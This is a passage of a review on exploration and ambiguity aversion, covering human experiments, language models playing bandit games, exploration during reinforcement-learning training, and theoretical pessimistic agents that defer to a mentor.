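Investment experiments test whether ambiguity makes people act sooner or wait for more information. In *Should I Stay or Should I Go?*, Viefers (2012) gave subjects an option on the future sum of a series of random changes (a random walk). Subjects who did not know the probabilities waited for higher profits before investing than subjects who did, and they invested later on average. Ambiguity aversion predicts this delay because investing exposed them to the ambiguous payoffs.

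Della Seta, Gryglewicz and Kort (2013), in *Willingness to Wait Under Risk and Ambiguity*, reversed the situation. In their experiment, the payoff from investing was certain, but waiting was ambiguous because the opportunity could disappear. The project's value grew steadily at a rate $\mu$, the cost of investing was $C$, and the opportunity expired at a rate $\lambda$ that might be high or low. If an investor with a discount rate $r$ knew $\lambda$, the best time to invest would be when the project's value reached

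$$V^*=\frac{\beta}{\beta-1}\,C,\qquad \beta=\frac{r+\lambda}{\mu}.$$

With no discounting, a growth rate of 5% and a cost of 10, the investor should wait until the opportunity is worth 20 if the expiry rate is 10%, but only 13.3 if it is 20%. An ambiguity-averse investor worries about the high expiry rate, so they should invest sooner when the probability of that rate becomes more ambiguous. The investor also learns by waiting, because each period the opportunity survives is evidence that the expiry rate is low.

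Subjects waited longer under greater ambiguity. They also waited longer when the two possible expiry rates were further apart, as the model predicts for greater risk. Della Seta and colleagues conclude that their findings are inconsistent with ambiguity aversion in this kind of decision. They suggest that attitudes measured with simple lotteries may not describe behaviour in more complex problems, or that people respond differently to new information when the initial probabilities are unknown.

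This experiment is much like a bandit problem with one safe arm. Investing gives a known payoff and ends learning, while waiting is uncertain and yields information. The results are therefore more direct evidence against the theory than Viefers's are for it. A tendency to delay when a situation is unclear would explain the results of both experiments, whichever action was ambiguous. To separate that tendency from ambiguity aversion, an experiment would have to use the same subjects and task and change only whether waiting or investing was ambiguous.

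### When more choices lie ahead

Psychologists have found that people can seek out uncertain options when they expect to use what they learn. In the Horizon Task, which Robert Wilson and colleagues introduced in 2014, a participant first sees four results, either two from each of two options or three from one and one from the other. The participant then makes either one free choice or six. When participants had six free choices rather than one, they chose the less familiar option more often on the first, and they also chose more randomly.

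People have the same evidence before that first choice in both cases, so a fixed dislike of ambiguity, a liking for novelty or a pessimistic prior would affect both choices in much the same way. The increase with the horizon therefore shows that people give some weight to the future value of information, though not necessarily as much as an optimal learner would.

An ambiguity-averse learner could behave in the same way. The maxmin learner in the running example refused the unknown arm when the horizon was two periods but tried it when the horizon was six. Anderson's subjects could also have experimented more with a longer horizon and still have experimented less than was optimal. His experiment compares behaviour with an optimal level, while the Horizon Task measures how behaviour changes with the horizon.

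Other psychologists estimate an uncertainty bonus from choices. A common model makes the probability of choosing option A over option B an increasing function of

$$w_1(\bar x_A-\bar x_B)+w_2(s_A-s_B),$$

where $\bar x$ is the estimated mean payoff and $s$ is the person's uncertainty about it. A positive $w_2$ means that people favour the option they know less about, much as UCB1 does. The results vary between tasks. In 2006, Nathaniel Daw and colleagues found no such bonus in a game with four slot machines whose average payoffs drifted over time, but in 2018 Samuel Gershman found one in two-armed bandits.

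The number $w_2$ rises with the value of information and falls with dislike of ambiguity, so a person in whom the two effects cancel out would appear indifferent to uncertainty. Changing the horizon, or selling the information separately as Anderson did, helps to tell the effects apart.

The two experiments also offer different kinds of options. In the Horizon Task, participants see only a few results from each option, so they don't know either payoff distribution for certain, and in Li's theory ambiguity about each option makes the other more attractive. They also play many short games and can learn from earlier ones what a typical option is worth. Meyer and Shi's subjects could always return to an airline with a known record, so an ambiguity-averse person could stay with that airline. People could therefore be curious in the Horizon Task and still be cautious when they have a familiar alternative.

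### Farmers and new crops

Farmers' choices show whether these attitudes matter outside the laboratory. Engle-Warnick and Laszlo cite their earlier work with Javier Escobal, which links ambiguity aversion to Peruvian farmers' choices of new technology. In a 2014 study of grain farmers in the American Midwest, Bradford Barham and colleagues found that ambiguity-averse farmers adopted genetically modified, insect-resistant corn sooner than others did. They found no such effect for modified soy.

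The result for corn makes sense if farmers know less about next year's insect damage than about the new seed. The familiar crop is then more ambiguous, so the new seed is the cautious choice.

Adoption dates are an imperfect measure of experimentation because a farmer who plants a small plot or watches a neighbour's field may learn a great deal before appearing in the data as an adopter. To measure experimentation directly, a study would have to record small trials and what each farmer could see on neighbouring farms, along with attitudes to risk and ambiguity.

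## How language models explore in bandit tasks

A language model is a program trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next. It can play a bandit game described in words. An experimenter can then record every trial and all the information the model had about the game at the time, which is rarely possible with farmers.

The experimenter describes the arms, for example as five coloured buttons, and asks the model to earn as much as it can over a stated number of rounds. In each round, the model names a button, a program draws the payoff, and the experimenter adds the result to the prompt, the text that the model reads before its next choice. The model's weights, the numbers that its training adjusted, stay the same throughout the game, so the model can learn about the buttons only from the prompt.

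### Measures of exploration

Studies such as *DORA Explorer* (2026) measure a model's regret, as computer scientists do for bandit algorithms. But luck strongly affects rewards in short games, and long games are expensive because each round requires another query to the model. Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues (*Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?*, 2024) therefore looked for signs of failure that show up early.

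A run is a "suffix failure" if the model never plays the best arm after a given round. The opposite error is to keep playing all the arms about equally often, however much the model has learned about them. Krishnamurthy and colleagues measure this by multiplying the least-played arm's share of plays by the number of arms, so 1 means that every arm was played equally often.

A suffix failure, in which the model stops playing the best arm for the rest of the run, resembles a certainty trap. But the model may have stopped for reasons other than ambiguity aversion, and a finite run can't show that it would never have returned to that arm.

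### GPT-4 in 2024

Krishnamurthy and colleagues tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2, all from 2023. In their main problem, one arm paid 1 with probability 0.6, and the other four each paid 1 with probability 0.4. Some prompts hinted that the model should balance exploration and exploitation, some replaced the list of past rounds with each arm's number of plays and average payoff, and some asked the model to reason before answering. The table shows results over 100 rounds, with ten runs for each GPT-4 prompt.

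| Player | Never played the best arm in the second half | Evenness of play | Rounds on the best-looking arm | Median reward |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| UCB1-type algorithm | 2% | 0.18 | 76% | 0.55 |
| Thompson sampling | 1% | 0.28 | 62% | 0.47 |
| Greedy algorithm | 48% | 0.05 | 100% | 0.40 |
| GPT-4, basic prompt | 50% | 0.03 | 52% | 0.63 |
| GPT-4, summary only | 60% | 0.07 | 99% | 0.60 |
| GPT-4, replies with probabilities | 0% | 0.41 | 45% | 0.33 |
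| GPT-4, hint, summary and reasoning | 0% | 0.33 | 69% | 0.47 |

In the last column, 0 is the average payoff of an inferior arm and 1 is that of the best arm. GPT-4 with the basic prompt had a higher median reward than either exploring algorithm, although half of its runs ended in suffix failure. Some runs settled on the best arm early and did very well, and 100 rounds were too few for the reward lost in the other runs to show in the median. When Krishnamurthy and colleagues extended the game to 500 rounds, over 60% of the 20 runs failed and GPT-4 earned much less than the algorithms.

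Only the prompt in the last row avoided both kinds of failure, and only when it ended with a reminder to reason. Without the reminder, three of ten runs failed.

With only ten runs, a prompt with a true failure rate of 26% would still show no failures about 5% of the time. Krishnamurthy and colleagues therefore ran the successful prompt 40 more times over 200 rounds, and it failed once (3%). The same prompt with the full list of past rounds instead of the summary failed five times (12%). They conclude that the summary is important, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

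### Newer models

Later models also tend to stop exploring early. In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) tested three sizes of Google's Gemma 2 on 64 bandit problems with ten arms. Over 50 rounds, the smallest model tried 40% of the arms on average and the two larger ones tried 65%. The models tried few new arms after the tenth round. When they did not reason before each answer, all three tried only about 25%. When the experimenters made the largest model try every arm at the start, it did almost as well as a UCB algorithm.

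*Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads* (2026) gave DeepSeek, Gemini 2.5 and GPT-4.1 a choice between two equally good arms. The models nearly always began with the same arm. At their least random settings, DeepSeek and Gemini switched after only 3% of losses and GPT-4.1 after 9%. People divided their choices about evenly between the arms. *Controlling Large Language Model Agents with Entropic Activation Steering* (2024) also found that a model picked one of two equally good arms and stayed with it. Staying with one arm does not reduce a model's expected payoff when the arms are equally good, so these results show only that the models persist.

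*Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (2026) tested an agent based on a language model that delegated work to one of two other agents in each of 50 rounds. One of the two was better. Across 30 runs, the models tended to choose the better agent either almost every time or almost never. They usually settled on one agent in the first few rounds, and sticking with that choice hurt their results when it was the worse agent.

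*Comparing Exploration-Exploitation Strategies of LLMs and Humans* (2025) estimated how strongly people and language models favour options they are uncertain about, a measure similar to the uncertainty bonus in the psychologists' models. Language models that reasoned before answering reached human levels when the payoff distributions were stable, but fell short when the distributions changed over time.

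The wording of the prompt matters too. In *Exploration with Foundation Models* (2025), models often settled early on an inferior arm when the prompt stated only a general goal and did not tell them to explore. In *TextBandit* (2025), four small models that had to answer without reasoning chose the best arm 25% to 89% of the time, depending on the model. Size did not explain the differences, since Qwen3-4B scored 89% and the larger Qwen3-8B only 38%.

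### Discovering the rules by acting

In a bandit problem, the player knows the rules and has to learn only the payoffs. In ARC-AGI-3, a test from the ARC Prize Foundation, an AI system has to work out the rules of unfamiliar environments by acting in them. People can solve every environment, but the leading AI systems scored below 1% when the test came out in March 2026. Those scores may not reflect what later systems can do. The same is true of the bandit results above, most of which come from older or smaller models.

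A system that only repeated familiar actions would be very unlikely to do well on the test, so a high score would show that the system can explore when a task requires it. A low score is harder to interpret, because the score also depends on how well the system infers rules, plans and remembers.

We also can't infer the system's attitude to ambiguity from the score, because even a highly ambiguity-averse player would have a reason to explore. A player that avoids unfamiliar actions cannot work out the rules, so it has no safe arm to choose.

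### Collecting evidence without risking a payoff

In *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models*, Guiomar, Torre and colleagues (2026) use a four-button game that separates choosing what to observe from earning a payoff. One button shows red with probability 0.9 and green otherwise, while the other three show each colour half the time. The player presses one button per round for 2 to 15 rounds, then says which button is biased. Only this final answer counts, so no press carries a direct penalty. In some rounds, up to three of the buttons are unavailable.

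Each button starts with a 25% chance of being the biased one. A red result raises that button's chance to 37.5%, and a green result lowers it to about 6%. The best strategy is to always press the available button that is most likely to be biased. A player that does this and then names the most likely button is right 67.8% of the time. The 46 people who completed the experiment were right about 61% of the time, and the best models did about as well.

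Guiomar and colleagues split the remaining shortfall into losses from poor sampling and poor inference. They calculate how often a perfect reasoner would have been right given the player's evidence. The loss from poor sampling is the optimal success rate minus this rate, and the loss from poor inference is this rate minus the player's actual success rate.

Across eight models tested at two levels of reasoning effort, more reasoning reduced inference loss by 10.9 percentage points but sampling loss by only 3.0. Several models drew conclusions from their evidence at least as well as people did. But every model had a higher sampling loss than people, and the difference was statistically significant in all but one case.

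Some models have trouble choosing informative observations even when they have nothing to lose. Ambiguity aversion does not explain this weakness, because pressing a button carries no uncertain payoff. Early commitment does not explain it either, at least for GPT-5 with little reasoning, which chose what to press almost regardless of the evidence and needed to return to the leading candidate more often.

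### Labels and negative numbers

A bandit algorithm such as UCB1 uses only payoffs, but a language model also reads the names of the arms. *Semantic Bandits* (Austin, Suleman and Cheung, 2026) tested the effect of these names with three arms that paid 75, 50 and 25 on average. In one version, the arms were fields on a farm. In some runs, the fields had random codes for names. In others, the names ranked the fields as "Highest", "Intermediate" and "Lowest" or described the land, such as "Productive Grassland" or "Arid Desert". Misleading runs swapped the names of the best and worst fields.

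The table gives regret in the farm version when each field always paid the same amount. A value of 0 means the player always chose the best field, and 1 means it always chose the worst.

| Player | Random codes | Rank, correct | Rank, misleading | Land, correct | Land, misleading |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen3-32B | 0.15 | 0.03 | 0.71 | 0.10 | 0.28 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 0.47 | 0.03 | 0.91 | 0.01 | 0.97 |
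| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| UCB1 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

Qwen and OLMo explored less when the fields had informative names. This spared them from trying bad fields when the names were correct, but led to very poor results when the names were misleading. If a model tries the field called "Highest", gets 25 every time and relies on the name, it will infer that the other fields yield less and keep choosing "Highest". This is a self-confirming equilibrium, and an ambiguity-neutral learner equally confident in the names would end up in it too.

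Misleading descriptions barely affected Gemini in the farm task, but in a clothing recommendation task its regret rose from 0.07 with correct descriptions to 0.56 with misleading ones. These figures come from only ten runs per condition, and Austin and colleagues say that firm statistical claims would need more.

The sign of the payoffs also changed how much the models explored. When Austin and colleagues subtracted 100 from every payoff, so that the arms averaged −25, −50 and −75, the models tried more arms. In another test, the researchers forced the model to start with the arm whose name it favoured and set that arm's payoff between −2 and 2. Qwen and OLMo were much more likely to switch after a payoff below zero. Gemini showed this effect only in the clothing task with descriptive names.

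Subtracting the same amount from every payoff changes neither the best arm nor the regret from missing it. It also doesn't change the choices of a maxmin learner that is told about the subtraction. The language models weren't told, and received only a negative number. Austin and colleagues think the models had learned from text to expect rewards on a certain scale. If so, a model would switch after a loss because it expected more from an untried arm, and its attitude to ambiguity need not have changed.

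Warning the models that names might mislead and telling them to explore made them try more arms. This usually lowered regret when the names were misleading and raised it when they were correct.

### When a language model helps a bandit algorithm

A language model can also supply predictions to a bandit algorithm that makes the choices. This is one of many combinations that Chen, Lv and Xie (2026), in *A Component-Based Survey of Interactions Between Large Language Models and Multi-Armed Bandits*, review. Berdica, Acero and colleagues (2026), in *When Do We Need LLMs?*, test when such predictions are worth their cost. Their algorithm asks the model several times what an arm will pay in the current situation. It then ranks the arm by

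$$\hat\mu+\beta\hat\sigma,$$

where $\hat\mu$ is the mean of the answers, $\hat\sigma$ is their standard deviation and $\beta$ is 1. As in UCB1, the second term is a bonus for uncertainty.

In a simulated film recommendation task, the language model helped when payoffs depended on the meaning of a text. In one case, a version that predicted all the payoffs together had a regret of 2.6, compared with 8.2 and 10.2 for two numerical algorithms. In another, its regret was 35.6, compared with 43.2 for the better numerical algorithm. Another query to a language model set the payoffs in this second case, which may have made them easier for a language model to predict. When payoffs were a simple linear function of numbers, a numerical algorithm did best.

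Berdica and colleagues also gave numerical algorithms text in the form of embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the text's meaning. These algorithms were at least as accurate as those based on language models and cost far less. Berdica and colleagues propose using the arms' embeddings to decide in advance whether a language model is worth the expense.

A weakness of the bonus in their algorithm is that it measures how much the model's answers vary, which may differ from how little the model knows. In the farm experiment, a model that is sure a field called "Arid Desert" must be poor could give the same low number every time. The field would then get almost no bonus, even if no one had ever tried it.

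### Is the shortfall ambiguity aversion?

Many of these models try few arms and stay with an early success, as an ambiguity-averse learner might. But standard bandit tests are poor tests of ambiguity aversion, because every arm usually starts out unknown, which leaves the model no safe alternative. Other explanations can also account for much of this behaviour.

A greedy model plays the arm with the highest average so far. Suppose a familiar arm has succeeded in 50 of 100 trials and a new one in 3 of 4. A greedy model plays the new arm, while a sufficiently ambiguity-averse model stays with the familiar one. When GPT-4 had a summary of past results but did not reason, it played the arm with the highest average in 99% of rounds, which suggests greedy choice. This evidence is weak because the arm with the highest average in a model's own games is usually also the one it has played most, so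 an ambiguity-averse model would usually choose it too. An experimenter could get stronger evidence by writing histories like the example above directly into the prompt.

With the basic prompt, GPT-4 chose the best-looking arm in only 52% of rounds, so greed doesn't explain its behavior. It often stayed with one arm for several rounds, and it failed in half of its runs. Krishnamurthy and colleagues also found that it is hard to tell from single choices whether a player is too greedy. When they gave ready-made histories to a UCB algorithm, it picked the least-tried arm between 9% and 46% of the time, depending on how they had generated the histories.

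A model may also misread the history or miscalculate from it. Schmied and colleagues tested this by asking the largest Gemma 2 model to calculate the UCB indexes and then act on them. It identified the right arm in 87% of cases. In those cases, it played that arm only 21% of the time, and 58% of the time it played the best of the arms it had already tried. By the paper's definitions, the model in that 58% had worked out that it should try a new arm but chose a familiar one.

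The smallest Gemma 2 model chose whichever arm appeared most often in the history up to 96% of the time, even when that arm gave low rewards. This result looks the most like ambiguity aversion, but habit could also explain it. Schmied and colleagues think the tendency comes from training on text. The largest model copied the most frequent arm only 14% of the time, but it could still favour actions already in the prompt.

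Strong expectations from text reduce exploration in some models. Qwen's regret matched UCB1's when the fields were named with random codes, which gave no information about which field was better. It explored too little when the names made it confident about fields it had never tried, which is the opposite of ambiguity aversion. OLMo explored too little even with random codes, so its lack of exploration must have at least one other cause.

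A model may also plan as if few rounds remained, regardless of the number given in the prompt. The Horizon Task, which varies only the number of choices left, could test for this. If the model explored no more when it had more choices left, it would probably be ignoring the future value of information. As with people, an increase in exploration wouldn't rule out ambiguity aversion.

### Ellsberg's urn and language models

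Some models prefer known probabilities. Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, asked small open-weight models to choose between two urns. One held 25 red and 25 black balls, and the other held 50 balls in an unspecified mix. In the sample prompt, drawing a red ball from either urn paid $30. Most of the models chose the known urn almost every time, far more often than people typically do. One version of OLMo seemed neutral because its choices depended mostly on the order of the options.

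Risk aversion doesn't seem to explain the choices of Qwen3-4B, the model that Tak and colleagues studied most closely. When it chose between a sure amount and a gamble with known odds, it switched to the gamble almost exactly where the expected payoff passed the sure amount.

The test doesn't measure how strong the preference is, because a model that was nearly indifferent but always broke ties in favour of the known urn would also choose it every time. An experimenter could measure the strength by reducing the number of red balls in the known urn until the model switched. A neutral model with an estimate that half the balls in the other urn were red would switch as soon as the known urn held 24 red balls out of 50. A maxmin model whose lowest estimate of that share was 30% would stay until the known urn held fewer than 15.

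Since only red won in the sample prompt, the model may also have treated the unknown urn as likely to hold few red balls. Letting it choose the winning colour would help rule this out. Ellsberg's urns are also a standard textbook example, so a model may repeat the answer people are known to give.

*Behavioral Economics of AI* (2026) also lists a question from Ellsberg among its tests, but the prompt under that heading is about which of two hospitals records more days on which over 60% of the babies are boys. That question is about sample size and doesn't measure ambiguity aversion.

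No published study appears to have measured both ambiguity attitude and exploration in the same model, but two separate studies tested Qwen3-4B. It strongly preferred the known urn in Tak and colleagues' study, yet it chose the best arm most often of the four models in *TextBandit*. This suggests that a model can prefer known odds and still find a good arm. But Tak and colleagues let the model reason before answering and *TextBandit* did not, so the two results may not describe the same behaviour.

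A joint test of ambiguity aversion and exploration could offer a model one arm with stated odds and one without. It could use Anderson's two measures: the safe payoff at which the model gives up the unknown arm, and the price it would pay to learn that arm's true quality. The experimenter could also try to change the model's attitude to ambiguity directly. Tak and colleagues made two models choose the known urn less often by adding a pattern associated with sadness to their internal activity. If the same change also made those models try unknown arms more often, that would be some evidence that ambiguity aversion and exploration are linked, although the pattern might affect exploration in other ways.

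## What training and design do to an AI learner's exploration

Training a language model by reinforcement learning involves two learners, and one can explore a great deal while the other explores very little. The first is the training algorithm, which has the model attempt many tasks, scores the attempts and adjusts the model's weights. It must learn which attempts earn reward. The second is the trained model, whose weights stay fixed after training. It must learn what its options are worth in each new situation.

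Suppose the practice task is the two-period version of the running example, and the unknown arm is good in 30% of games. The training algorithm compares three policies. Always playing the safe arm earns 1.00 per game on average, trying the unknown arm once and staying only after a success earns 0.91, and always playing the unknown arm earns 0.76. If the algorithm uses UCB1 to choose which policy the model practises, it tests all three many times and eventually chooses the safe policy almost always. The optimistic training algorithm therefore produces a model that never tries the unknown arm. If users later give that model six-period games, it earns 3.00 per game, compared with about 3.11 for the best plan.

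Conversely, an algorithm that trains a model to copy UCB1's recorded choices does not itself explore, but the model it produces may.

### Exploration while the weights change

*Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes writing an answer as a series of choices. The state is the prompt plus the text so far, the action is the next token (a word or part of one), and the reward usually comes only at the end. The chosen token determines the next state, so all the randomness comes from the model's token probabilities. The simplest way to explore is to sample tokens from those probabilities.

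GRPO, a widely used training algorithm, samples a group of answers to each question and compares their rewards. The advantage of answer $i$, which determines how much the update favours it, is

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r)}{\text{standard deviation}(r)}.$$

If 4 of 16 answers are correct and earn a reward of 1, while the rest earn 0, each correct answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all 16 are wrong, every advantage is zero, and the algorithm learns nothing from the question. A model that answers correctly 1% of the time gets all 16 wrong 85% of the time. Like a bandit learner, the algorithm cannot learn the value of an answer that the model never gives.

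Training also loses its signal when a model succeeds too often. *Too Correct to Learn* (2026) reports that strong models can stop exploring on standard benchmarks because they give too few wrong answers to compare with the right ones.

Researchers often track exploration by the entropy of the model's token probabilities, $H=-\sum_i p_i\log p_i$, which is zero when the model always picks the same token. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a search agent whose entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 training steps. If every choice were between two tokens, the probability of the less likely one would have fallen from about 4.7% to 1.3%. Rewards make successful answers more likely, so the model samples fewer alternatives and has fewer chances to find a better one. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) traces the fall in entropy mainly to tokens with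 positive advantages. This can happen without any aversion to ambiguity, since the algorithm doesn't evaluate answers the model hasn't sampled.

One remedy is to raise the sampling temperature, which makes unlikely tokens more likely. *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (2025) cites evidence that this delays the collapse without preventing it. Another is to add a reward for entropy. The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) compares weights of 0.001 and 0.005 for this reward and finds that the larger one prevents collapse more effectively and gives better test results. But *Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Semantic and Token Entropy for LLM Reasoning* (2025) finds that maximizing entropy directly can make entropy explode and destabilize training.

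Whether an exploration bonus keeps a model's answers varied depends on the bonus's size and timing. *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (2026) trained a small model on ten-option questions, rewarding it for agreeing with the majority of its own answers, correct or not. The paper predicts how large the bonus must be to prevent collapse, the loss of variety in the answers. Every run collapsed at 0.8 times the predicted threshold, and none did at about 1.2 times. With one form of the bonus, an amount large enough to prevent collapse sometimes failed to reverse it.

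### A bonus for rare answers

According to *Poly-EPO* (2026), standard algorithms such as GRPO do not explicitly reward optimistic exploration. In *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning*, Song, Kempe and Munos (2025) add such a reward when training two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, on mathematics questions.

They first compared ordinary training with repeated sampling from the untrained model. Training solved new questions faster at first, but eventually solved fewer for the same total number of samples. The model's answers became less varied even on questions it had never solved, although the algorithm makes no direct update on those questions. All the questions share the same weights, so the model's growing certainty about solved questions spread to unsolved ones.

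The number of possible texts is far too large to count how often the model has tried each one. But the untrained models gave fewer than 50 different final answers per question on average, so Song and colleagues count those instead. If the model has already given answer $a$ to question $x$ a total of $N(x,a)$ times, the bonus is proportional to

$$\min\left\{1,\frac{1}{\sqrt{N(x,a)}}\right\}.$$

This bonus helped the models solve more questions during training, but it did not reliably improve their test results. A bandit learner benefits from trying an arm again because payoffs are noisy, but here a single check settles whether an answer is correct. Song and colleagues suggest the bonus fell short because it keeps rewarding a model for repeating a rare wrong answer. They therefore subtract a constant from it. With a constant of 0.5, the bonus rewards answers the model has given fewer than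 four times and penalizes those it has given more often. This version improved test results for both models.

Their second method penalizes repeated answers within the same batch, to keep the model's answers varied after training. On unsolved questions, the model gave 5.39 different answers per batch of eight, compared with 4.86 with the bonus for historically rare answers and 4.81 without any bonus. But it solved fewer questions during training than the model trained with the bonus for rare answers. Song and colleagues point out that an algorithm can explore thoroughly and still return a model that always gives the same answer, which is often the aim in reinforcement learning theory.

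Varied answers also do not show that the trained model explores in the bandit sense. It may give eight different answers at random, without choosing any of them in order to learn from the result.

### Teaching a model to explore

A more direct approach is to train the model on exploration problems. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Greedy Wins*, trained Qwen 2.5 models on bandit games with five arms and 50 rounds. One version learned from worked examples of UCB calculations. Others learned by reinforcement, with a reward based on the game's payoffs, on the regret of each choice, or on whether the choice matched UCB's. The table shows results for the larger model over 64 games of 300 rounds.

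| Player | Average reward | Rounds on the best arm | Games without the best arm from round 150 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Before bandit training | 0.79 | 63% | 0 |
| Worked examples of UCB | 1.05 | 81% | 4 |
| Reward from payoffs | 1.01 | 80% | 3 |
| Reward based on regret | 1.01 | 81% | 4 |
| Reward for matching UCB | 1.05 | 86% | 6 |
| UCB | 1.04 | 81% | 3 |
| Greedy algorithm | 1.01 | 72% | 16 |

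Training greatly improved average rewards, but it also introduced runs in which the model abandoned the best arm. The difference between six such games and UCB's three could easily be chance. The model's written reasoning gives better evidence that it had learned to explore less persistently than its teacher. In 98% of its explanations, the model with a reward for matching UCB used the bonus

$$C\sqrt{\frac{\ln(n+1)}{n}},$$

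where $n$ is the number of plays of that arm and $C$ is a constant. UCB has $\ln t$ in the numerator, where $t$ is the number of rounds so far. With $C=0.5$, UCB's bonus for an arm with four plays rises from 0.49 in round 50 to 0.60 in round 300, but the model's bonus stays at 0.32 until it plays the arm again. It can therefore abandon an arm for good.

Chen and colleagues attribute this partly to the teacher, UCB. As a game goes on, UCB mostly plays the arm with the highest average, so rewarding the learner for matching it mostly rewards greedy choices. Even in the first 50 rounds, UCB made the greedy choice 83% of the time. The choices that distinguish it from a greedy algorithm are rare, so they have little effect on training.

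The skill transferred to games six times as long as those in training and, to some extent, between games with normally distributed payoffs and games that paid 1 or 0. But a model that had learned UCB calculations from games without negative payoffs made systematic arithmetic errors when it met them. The smaller model, with 3 billion parameters, improved with UCB as a teacher but not with the regret-based reward.

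Schmied and colleagues found that reinforcement learning increased exploration in bandit problems and tic-tac-toe. The apparent conflict with Chen and colleagues' result may arise because the models behaved differently before training. Schmied and colleagues' models left many arms untried, whereas the larger Qwen model chose the arm with the highest average in only 49% of the first 50 rounds. Training could raise rewards for both kinds of model while making the first explore more and the second explore less.

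*Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* (2025) presents LaMer, a training method that counts rewards across several attempts at a task and lets the model reflect on its results between them. Exploring in one attempt can therefore raise the total reward by improving later attempts. If training counts only the reward from a single attempt, information that would help on the next one has no value, much as in the last period of a bandit problem. In the puzzle Sokoban, for example, a player can push a box into a corner and never get it out, but the next attempt starts with a fresh board, so the mistake yields information and ruins only one attempt. LaMer improved performance over ordinary reinforcement learning by 11% on Sokoban, 14% on MineSweeper and 19% on a simulated shopping site, and it also did better on harder and unfamiliar tasks.

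### A pessimist with a mentor

Designers can also make a learner cautious on purpose. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, define an idealized agent that starts with a single prior over models of the world and updates it by Bayes' rule. At each step, the agent ranks the models by probability and keeps the most likely ones until their total probability exceeds $\beta$. It then prefers the policy with the highest worst-case value over those models:

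$$\pi^\beta=\arg\max_\pi\min_{\nu\in\mathcal M^\beta}V_\nu^\pi,$$

where $\mathcal M^\beta$ is the set of models it keeps and $V_\nu^\pi$ is the value of policy $\pi$ if model $\nu$ is true. A larger $\beta$ makes the agent more pessimistic. Unlike a maxmin learner with a fixed set of priors, this agent can eventually drop a bad model from the set.

In the running example, suppose $\beta=0.95$ and the agent initially thinks the unknown arm is equally likely to be good or bad. It considers both models, so it would always choose the safe arm.

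Cohen and Hutter give their agent a mentor, such as a person or a policy known to be safe, that can choose an action for it. To decide whether to defer, the agent draws one model of the world and one model of the mentor at random from its beliefs, as in Thompson sampling. It defers if, under these models, the mentor's policy would beat the agent's worst-case value by more than a random margin, or if that worst-case value is zero.

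Suppose the agent knows that its mentor always plays the unknown arm. Half the time, the agent draws the model in which the arm is good and the mentor's policy is worth 0.8. If the margin is uniform between 0 and 2, it has a 15% chance of being below 0.3, so the agent initially defers in 7.5% of rounds. Once the arm has three more successes than failures, the agent's belief that the arm is good exceeds 0.98, and the agent drops the bad model and plays the arm itself. But if the mentor always plays the safe arm, the agent has no reason to defer and never discovers a good arm.

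Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent's policy eventually does at least as well as the mentor's, and that the probability that it defers to the mentor goes to zero. The proofs assume that the true models of the world and the mentor are among those the agent considers, and that actual rewards stay above some positive minimum. The agent can outperform its mentor. For example, if the mentor tosses a coin between an action with reward 1 and one with reward ½, the agent learns to choose the better action more than half the time.

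Their main safety result concerns any event $E$ that has never happened, provided that recognizing it is not too complex for the agent's models. The probability that the agent ever causes $E$ for the first time, without the mentor choosing the action, is at most

$$\frac{1-\beta}{c_E\,w(\mu)}.$$

Here $w(\mu)$ is the prior probability of the true model, and $c_E$ is the prior probability of a rival model divided by $w(\mu)$. The rival matches the true model until $E$ happens, then predicts zero reward forever. Until $E$ happens, both models fit the data equally well, so the ratio of their probabilities stays at $c_E$. If $\beta$ is high enough to keep the rival in the set, causing $E$ has a worst-case value of zero, and the agent either chooses something else or defers. Designers don't have to describe $E$ in advance.

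Cohen and Hutter use the mechanism behind the certainty trap as a safeguard. But the theorem applies to good events as well as bad ones, so an agent pessimistic enough to avoid a new kind of accident may also avoid a new kind of discovery unless its mentor makes that discovery first.

The required pessimism can be extreme. If $w(\mu)=0.01$ and $c_E=0.001$, keeping the bound below 1% requires $1-\beta$ to be less than one in ten million. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act alone at first, which could raise the probability of the true model considerably. Their performance results hold only in the limit, and the agent is impractical to compute unless its class of models is very simple. They also cite 2003 experiments by Chris Gaskett in which extreme worst-case planning did more harm than good.

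### When a mistake is permanent

The guarantee for the optimistic algorithm UCRL2 requires that the learner can get from any state to any other, a condition called ergodicity. Bandit problems meet this condition because every arm is still available in the next round. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) note in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* that much of reinforcement learning theory makes the same assumption.

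A strongly asymptotically optimal agent is one whose expected future reward approaches the best available from its current position, in every computable environment. This is a weak demand, because an agent in a trap can meet it by doing as well as possible within the trap. Yet Cohen and colleagues prove that if the true environment does not offer near-maximal rewards forever, then for any event, such an agent either causes it to happen or eventually has no recurring opportunity to bring it about. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent ends up either destroyed or, in their term, "incapacitated".

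The proof assumes that the agent tries some course of action only a finite number of times. Another environment could match everything the agent has seen so far but give maximal rewards forever once the agent tries again. To be optimal there too, the agent has to try again, and the same argument applies after every further try. If each try independently has a 0.1% chance of destroying the agent, it has a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 tries and a 0.005% chance of surviving 10,000.

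Like the argument about the pessimistic agent, this one relies on a false model that the data cannot rule out until the learner tries the untested action. An agent that must do well in every environment has to keep testing because the action might lead to permanent reward, while a sufficiently pessimistic agent never tests it because it might lead to permanent ruin.

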